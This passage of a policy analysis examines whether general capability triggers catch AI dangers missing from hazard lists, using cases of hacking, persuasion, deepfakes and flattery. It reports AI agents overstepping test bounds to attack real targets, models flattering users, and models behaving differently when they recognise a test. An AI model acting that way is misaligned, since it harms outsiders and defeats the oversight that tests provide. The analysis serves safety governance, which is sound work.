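| Hacking | Under assessment in 2025, absent in 2026 | Yes | No | Tests of hacking on real software |
| Persuasion | Only in a footnote | Yes | Only where another list named it | Academic experiments |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Not the small models behind many apps | No | Public outrage |
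| Flattery and delusions | No | The update at fault crossed nothing new | No | Users |
| Improper actions by agents | In part | Yes | No | Hacking tests |

### Hacking ability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put cyber operations under "ongoing assessment". The company would consult experts and test its models, but it set no threshold in advance for requiring stronger safeguards, partly because the same skills might help defenders. It also committed to considering limited access or a phased release for models with advanced hacking skills, which is close to what it did with Claude Mythos Preview a year later.

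By then the entry was gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when the company announced Mythos Preview, had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage and one for automated research. It also had a general trigger, which required Anthropic to publish an analysis of how the risks had changed if it released a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met this description, went through the listed dangers in its analysis and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It also withheld the model from general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. According to a footnote in the system card, the scaling policy did not require this.

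People who already suspected this danger found it with tests designed for it. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from an older hacking benchmark, so the benchmark was saturated. The model also found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute had tracked the same ability since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

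An informal judgement about general capability did play a small part. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held an extra 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review addressed a different danger, however. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and they approved it.

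In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy's structure missed the hacking danger, but somewhat reassuring that the company held the model back anyway. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic already knew about the model when it adopted that structure. Staff gained access to the early version on February 24, the day the structure took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and one can argue that hacking alone is not that severe. Mowshowitz understands the argument but thinks in practice the company needs to deal with hacking.

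### Persuasion

Persuasion featured even less in the 2025 policy. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". OpenAI had listed persuasion in the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025. Both companies later released models well above the general thresholds in force. Anthropic's general trigger led to assessments, but mainly against the listed thresholds.

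The EU's compute threshold did lead to some testing for this danger, because the EU pairs the threshold with a list of risks to assess. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The threshold selected Mythos Preview, and outside groups tested it in those four areas.

Academic researchers have supplied the most detailed public evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI model, and then asked again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, participants' opinions moved by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale after they talked with members of the public, 8.3 with elite competitive debaters,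 and about 12.9 with AI. The debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

Much of the advantage came from speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool. A capability index does not measure writing speed, and models far below the frontier also write faster than any person, so this part of the danger may have arrived well before the models that a general trigger selects. Factors other than speed also matter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political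 Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that seven frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements but differed in persuasiveness, with the Claude models ahead.

These experiments pay people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

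The covert version moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle was that the topic often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered it, although the researchers had chosen it because it seemed easy to bring up. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never encountered it.

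Low exposure cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who encountered the topic, it was less than 2 points for that group. The assistant could also mention the policy only in passing and at most once in a session, so its argument was much weaker than in an open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

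### Sexual deepfakes

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude are older than the hazard lists. DeepNude, the first to become widely known, appeared in 2019, four years before Anthropic published its first policy. Company lists cover only catastrophes, so they leave these apps out. The EU's AI Act had a list of banned practices, but the apps were not on it.

Many of the apps use open image models such as Stable Diffusion, whose 2022 version took about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. At the chip's full rated speed, that comes to at most 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold. Adapting the model to produce nudes adds very little computation. The other proxies also miss these models, because an image model cannot attempt software tasks or do AI research. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many harmless models.

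The scandal that led to a ban involved a much larger company, Elon Musk's xAI. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes global outrage over sexual images that people had made with the company's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Epoch AI's estimates put xAI's main language models far above the EU threshold. But their training compute did not indicate that the company would let users digitally undress strangers, and the public raised the alarm rather than a regulator examining a large model.

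The EU responded by extending its list. The amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the new bans have applied since December 2. They cover AI systems that a company puts on the market either for making such images or without reasonable measures to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Neither condition depends on how capable the system is.

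The ban came less than a year after the scandal, which is quick for legislation but was too late for the people in the pictures. Adding a danger to the list afterwards can work when the harm is visible and consists of many separate incidents, but it is a poor plan when the first incident might be a catastrophe.

### Flattery and delusions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise almost anything users wrote. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user on giving up medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

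OpenAI reported that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided a release measured flattery, and OpenAI let the good results outweigh the testers' unease. It later suggested that one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement.

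OpenAI had revised its hazard list ten days before the GPT-4o update, and the list did not include flattery. No general trigger could have made up for that omission, because the update changed how the model tended to behave without making it much more capable. Outside estimates already put GPT-4o above the EU's compute threshold, but the duties attached to that threshold did not apply until August 2025. A short round of further training would have added little to the model's total training compute.

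A more serious concern is that an agreeable chatbot may reinforce a user's delusions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. But if it made even one in a hundred of them worse, it would have harmed 5,600 people. A tester who read a thousand ordinary conversations might not find a single case.

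The link between flattery and general capability has also changed. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, more capable models flattered users more. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave flattering replies to fewer than 6% of OpenAI's prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Between the two releases, OpenAI had begun to measure flattery and train against it. A danger may therefore rise with capability only while developers ignore it. This gives some support to general triggers, because developers are not working to reduce unlisted dangers.

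### Agents that acted against real targets

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It gave them internet access and turned off their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets outside the test, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The commentary counts 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

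The commentary quotes the institute describing the conduct as "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". The most serious action was an attempted supply-chain attack, which targets software that other programs depend on. The model searched for its target by keyword and found the wrong one. Anthropic published its risk report before the investigation had ended and before the company had reviewed the transcripts. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good conduct in a test would not prove good conduct in real use.

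Anthropic's list did have a related entry, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz objects that the company's analysis of this danger concentrates on eight pathways to intentional harm, and so neglects harm a model causes incidentally while pursuing another goal. The harm from a model that attacks outsiders to complete a hacking exercise is closer to the incidental kind.

Mythos 5 was among the most capable models in the world, and its developer had already tested it at length. The institute discovered the conduct because it was measuring hacking skill and had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had missed similar evidence of its own. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident in every 47,000 cases of access. The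 company had run enough tests to produce the behaviour, but it did not search the results for it until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

### From ability to harm

How much harm a model causes depends on its abilities, its tendencies, how many people use it and for what, and the defences against it. A general trigger measures only ability, and usually not the specific ability that causes the harm.

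A model can become less likely to misbehave while becoming more capable of harm. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, because the model's rare bad actions could be much more serious. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great, even though a test of how often the model misbehaves would show an improvement.

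The number of users can matter more than a model's capability or its rate of harm per user. In a hypothetical example, a very capable model with 10,000 users harms one in 1,000 of them, or ten people. A weaker model with 100 million users harms one in 10,000, or 10,000 people. A capability threshold set between the two would flag only the first model, which harms fewer people. Anthropic treated tests of user wellbeing as less relevant for Mythos Preview because so few people would have access to it. That was reasonable for a restricted release, but such a judgement has to change when more people get access, even if the model stays the same.

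Defences matter most in hacking, where the same ability would do much more damage in an organisation without good security than in one with it. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The same model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program.

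National and industry figures show the combined effect of these factors, though not very clearly. The number of software vulnerabilities that researchers and companies record each year has long been rising, and attackers exploit only a small share of them.

Even if only a small share of flaws is exploited, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles and the share stays the same. These figures do not measure damage, however. One flaw in a program that everyone uses can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones, and a flaw that maintainers repair before attackers learn of it does no harm. The count also includes flaws found by both attackers and defenders, so a rise could mean that software is becoming safer.

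Incident databases have a similar weakness. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled over roughly the same period, so incidents may have become rarer relative to use, or journalists may have stopped reporting the common kinds. These databases also give a single entry to an episode that affected a very large number of people, such as the Grok scandal.

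The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes a similar gap between what models can do and what is known about the resulting harm. It finds that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real manipulation campaigns are not yet widespread. Later evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues goes beyond the report's conclusion about ability, while the eight-week experiment supports its caution about real use. The report also finds that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but there is no clear evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Sexual deepfakes and scams are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's performance or risks in real use.

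### Limits of the record

Five cases are too few to estimate how well general triggers work. The models had clearly crossed a trigger in only three of them (hacking, persuasion and the agents). If crossing a trigger started a search that found such dangers 60% of the time, the search would still miss three in a row about 6% of the time (0.4³), so three failures do not rule out a fairly good trigger. The reason for the failures is more informative than their number. In the hacking and persuasion cases, crossing the trigger mainly led to work on dangers that were already on a list, so almost nobody carried out the wider search that a catch-all trigger needs.

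Hindsight also affects which cases come to mind. Each of the five became known because somebody noticed a failure or a striking ability. If a general assessment led a developer to find and fix a problem quietly, the public would probably never hear of it, and triggers would look worse than they are. There may also be undiscovered dangers that both the lists and the triggers have missed, which would make triggers look better than they are.

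Precautions also make a danger harder to measure. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, so nobody can observe how many attacks a general release would have caused. A low number of attacks might mean that the danger was small or that the restriction worked. The tests with real internet access, on the other hand, may overstate the danger, because the institute had removed safeguards that ordinary users would have met.

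The most important limit is that all five dangers were already known. OpenAI already had an entry for cybersecurity, researchers had published tests of persuasion and flattery, and sexual deepfakes had been in the news for years. AI safety researchers had long warned that agents might ignore their instructions. Each danger was missing from a particular list because a company or legislature thought it too mild, too uncertain or outside the list's purpose. General triggers therefore have no public record of success or failure against dangers that nobody has described, which are the kind they are chiefly meant for.

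## What crossing a trigger should set off

Crossing a general trigger seldom leads to a search for dangers beyond those already named, partly because few rules require one.

### Three rules compared

Anthropic's May 2025 policy came close to requiring an open inquiry. When a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, Anthropic had to map its "threat models", each of which combines an attacker (if any), a route to the harm, the abilities the model would need, and the type of harm. The company had to make a compelling case that it had found the most likely and most serious threat models, and that those it had not evaluated did not carry substantial risk. It aimed to finish within about a month.

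This requirement put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company had to argue that nothing important was missing, so a colleague who suspected a gap did not have to prove that the danger was real. However, the requirement was part of a step that began "For each capability threshold", and the thresholds covered only weapons and AI research. Anthropic could read it as a duty to consider other routes to a biological weapon but not other kinds of harm.

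The penalty for failing also suited named dangers better than unlisted ones. If Anthropic could not make its case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and adopt its ASL-3 safeguards. Those included protection against theft, which would help with almost any danger, and defences against misuse of a particular ability, which nobody can design without first identifying the ability.

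Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires less. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. But the policy limits this comparison to three named threats: chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and automated research. It does not define "significantly", so Anthropic decides when the duty applies.

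Anthropic's regular risk reports leave slightly more room for unlisted risks. Each must explain how the company chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and the threats named in the policy are only a minimum. A critic can therefore ask why a danger is missing, but Anthropic has no duty to search for missing dangers. Under the policy, outside reviewers consider whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks" and how to reduce those risks further, but a reviewer who thought a risk was missing could still publish that objection.

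The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to manage a set list of risks and to look for others. *The EU Code of Practice* gives the four risks they must always manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify other systemic risks, signatories must follow a structured process that starts from broad categories, such as harm to public health or to society as a whole. They then write scenarios for each risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that developers must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

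| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the inquiry | Fourfold effective compute or six months of other improvements | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Search beyond the list | A case that no unevaluated threat carries substantial risk | None required | A structured process to identify other risks |
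| If the result is bad | Act as though the model had crossed a threshold | Explain why the benefits justify the risks | Reduce the risk or do not proceed |
| Who sees the result | Anthropic's board and trust, with key material made public | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

As written, the EU's process is the most open of the three. But a developer can go through every step, find nothing beyond the four standard risks, and still comply. Only someone who knows the model well could tell whether the search was serious.

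Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic published system cards and a report on its decision to adopt ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Since the 2026 rewrite, it has published two risk reports and analyses of individual models such as Mythos Preview. Signatories of the EU code send their full reports to the AI Office, so the public sees much less of those reports.

There is no well-known case of any of these inquiries finding a danger that was new to the field. The nearest example is Anthropic's treatment of sabotage by misaligned models. Its 2025 policy required the company to address this danger once a model could automate entry-level AI research, and by 2026 the danger had its own entry on the company's list. But researchers had written about it for years, so the change shows only that a company can extend its list.

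### What an open inquiry can include

In exploratory testing, people use a model without a fixed list of things to check. The EU code calls for some testing of this kind to find unexpected behaviour. Testers can use benchmark results to decide where to start. If a model does much better in one field than its general score predicts, the developer can ask experts in that field what a malicious person could do with the ability. The testers should have a version without safety training, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, because a safety-trained model may refuse to do something it is able to do. They can also search the records of earlier tests, which is how Anthropic eventually found that its models had hacked real websites.

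Testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one in 10,000 conversations, testers who read 1,000 have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An AI system can read that many, but it may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

A staged release provides many more conversations. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. If the developer first gives it to 100,000 people, about ten come to harm, compared with 10,000 after a release to 100 million. A staged release works for harms that are frequent and visible, but it offers little protection against one user who builds a weapon. It also requires the developer to keep control of the model, since nobody can recall parameters that other people have downloaded.

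Monitoring incidents after release can reveal an unlisted danger if the rules define an incident by its effect. The AI Act does this by counting a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, whatever the model did to cause it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposes a narrower definition. It covers stolen or tampered models, death or injury from loss of control, some kinds of deception, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has to be foreseeable. A harm that nobody foresaw might not count, although a court could decide that the developer should have foreseen it.

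Outside reviewers are useful in an open inquiry because they may not share the developer's assumptions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and 62 to 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, the range was 70 to 91%. These results reflect what experts expect to work against named types of risk.

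A reviewer who sees only the company's own report depends on what the company put in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees and could notice problems missing from the company's reports. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company.

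### Amodei's waiting period

All of these methods take time, and competing developers have little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposes a law with a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the period much longer.

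Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The main objection is that these waits are too short to slow AI progress by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much they would slow it. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than any person.

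| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during them.

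The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

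These criticisms matter more if the goal is to slow AI down than if it is to find unlisted dangers. Even if a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by only four months, testers would have 60 days with each much stronger model before it helped to build the next. That is twice as long as Anthropic allowed for a full assessment under its 2025 policy. A 14-day wait is long enough for METR to measure a task horizon, but probably not for a broad search for unlisted dangers.

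The rule would still need an accompanying requirement to carry out that search. Amodei's other proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and Lifland supports them. The waiting period also lets the developer release the model to the public on the first day, so it would do nothing to prevent an immediate danger such as hacking.

Some critics want a much longer delay. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring about that agreement. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued in September, before Amodei proposed the waiting period, that AI companies should be disciplined by product liability instead of a system of government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI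 to slow down*, notes that the EU's strict liability rules start on December 9. One advantage of liability is that a victim can sue even if nobody had listed the harm. But, like the rules on use that Perault favours, liability is weak against catastrophes.

### Combining several triggers

A rule can use more than one proxy. Suppose it uses training compute, task horizon and AI research automation, and crossing any of the three thresholds starts an inquiry into the model. Suppose also that each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones.

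If the errors are independent, all three triggers miss a dangerous model 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. A harmless model avoids an inquiry only if none of the triggers flags it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time, so about 27% of harmless models get an inquiry. If the triggers all make the same errors, using three gives the same results as using one.

The middle row of the table applies if scores on the three measures follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks.

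| Relation between the triggers | Dangerous models missed | False alarms among harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.8% | 27% |
| Correlation of 0.73 | 9% | 18% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 10% |

The evidence suggests that the three triggers miss many of the same dangerous models. All three would miss a biological design model such as Evo 2. If half of each trigger's misses were models like this and the rest were independent, the three triggers combined would still miss just over 10% of dangerous models. Almost all of those would be specialist models, which a fourth measure of general capability would also miss.

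Combining the measures is worthwhile because their errors do not overlap completely. For example, a high compute threshold could have missed GPT-5, while a task-horizon trigger would not have, and Anthropic's Model 2 stood out on research work but not on the general index. To catch more of the models that the combination misses, a regulator would need measures with different weaknesses, such as the number of users or reports of harm.

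A regulator could instead require two of the three triggers to be crossed. If the triggers' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms to about 3% but raise misses to about 10%. The better choice depends on what crossing a trigger sets off. Among 90 harmless models, the any-one rule would cause about 24 false alarms, compared with nine for a single trigger. The fifteen extra false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to a round of exploratory testing, but they would be much harder to justify if each imposes a 60-day wait.

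### Staying under the line

A threshold that brings costly duties gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, many labour rules apply from 50 employees, and unusually many companies have 49. An AI developer could do something similar by planning a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The scaling law given earlier predicts almost the same loss for both runs. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether any developer does this.

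Developers have other ways to avoid a trigger or the duties attached to it. A company can move compute from training a model to running it, or keep a model for internal work to avoid a duty that starts at release. Where the rule depends on the company's own judgement, the company can describe a large improvement as a modest one.

A large improvement can arrive in several small steps. If each of four successive models has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the total increase is about fivefold. A fourfold rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would miss this. Anthropic's 2025 rule compared each model with the last one fully assessed, so it would have required a new assessment by the fourth step.

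Heavier duties give developers a stronger incentive to avoid the threshold. Writing a report costs little compared with training a frontier model, while a two-month delay in a close race could lose a company its lead. This is a reason to attach light duties to the threshold itself and delay a model only if an inquiry finds something worrying. It also helps if someone can order an inquiry into a model just below the threshold. The European Commission has that power, and Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the executive responsible for the policy. Combining triggers also makes avoidance harder, because a developer has to stay under every threshold at once.

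### Triggers based on the company

Another approach is to apply frontier rules to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie Endowment paper cited earlier for its criticism of rules on models. The rules would cover companies above a certain size, such as those that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

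These rules would suit unlisted dangers because they would cover everything a large developer does, including models it never releases and systems built from several models. The developer also could not escape them by moving compute from training to use, and staying below the threshold would mean giving up much of its research. Small startups would be exempt without having to prove anything about their models.

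Dangerous models do not come only from rich companies, so a trigger based on a company's AI research spending would miss some of them. The Arc Institute, which released Evo 2, is a non-profit research organisation far below such a threshold. The trigger would also miss smaller developers that later reproduce the largest companies' abilities, unless the duties applied to any developer whose models had those abilities, for example through a hazard list that covers everyone. Spending is also easier to disguise than it looks, since a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research. The trigger also would not help an inspector decide which of a company's many models to examine first.

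Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The companies in the next table are invented.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
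| Established developer | 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Well-funded startup | 10²⁶ | $50 million | $800 million | No |
| Efficient large developer | 8 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $3 billion | No |

The financial conditions exempt small companies that train one large model, which partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds hurt startups. But requiring both a compute and a financial condition covers fewer developers, the opposite effect to the any-one rule, because a developer is exempt if it is below the compute threshold or below both financial thresholds. If a compute trigger and a company trigger each missed 20% of dangerous models independently, requiring both would miss 36%. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests a capability threshold may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least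 once a year.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress, and a company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, it would cover companies only once they had become large. By contrast, Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

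For unlisted dangers, the powers the draft gives the government matter more than which companies it covers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If they found an equally deadly danger of another kind, the government could not use this power to block the model.
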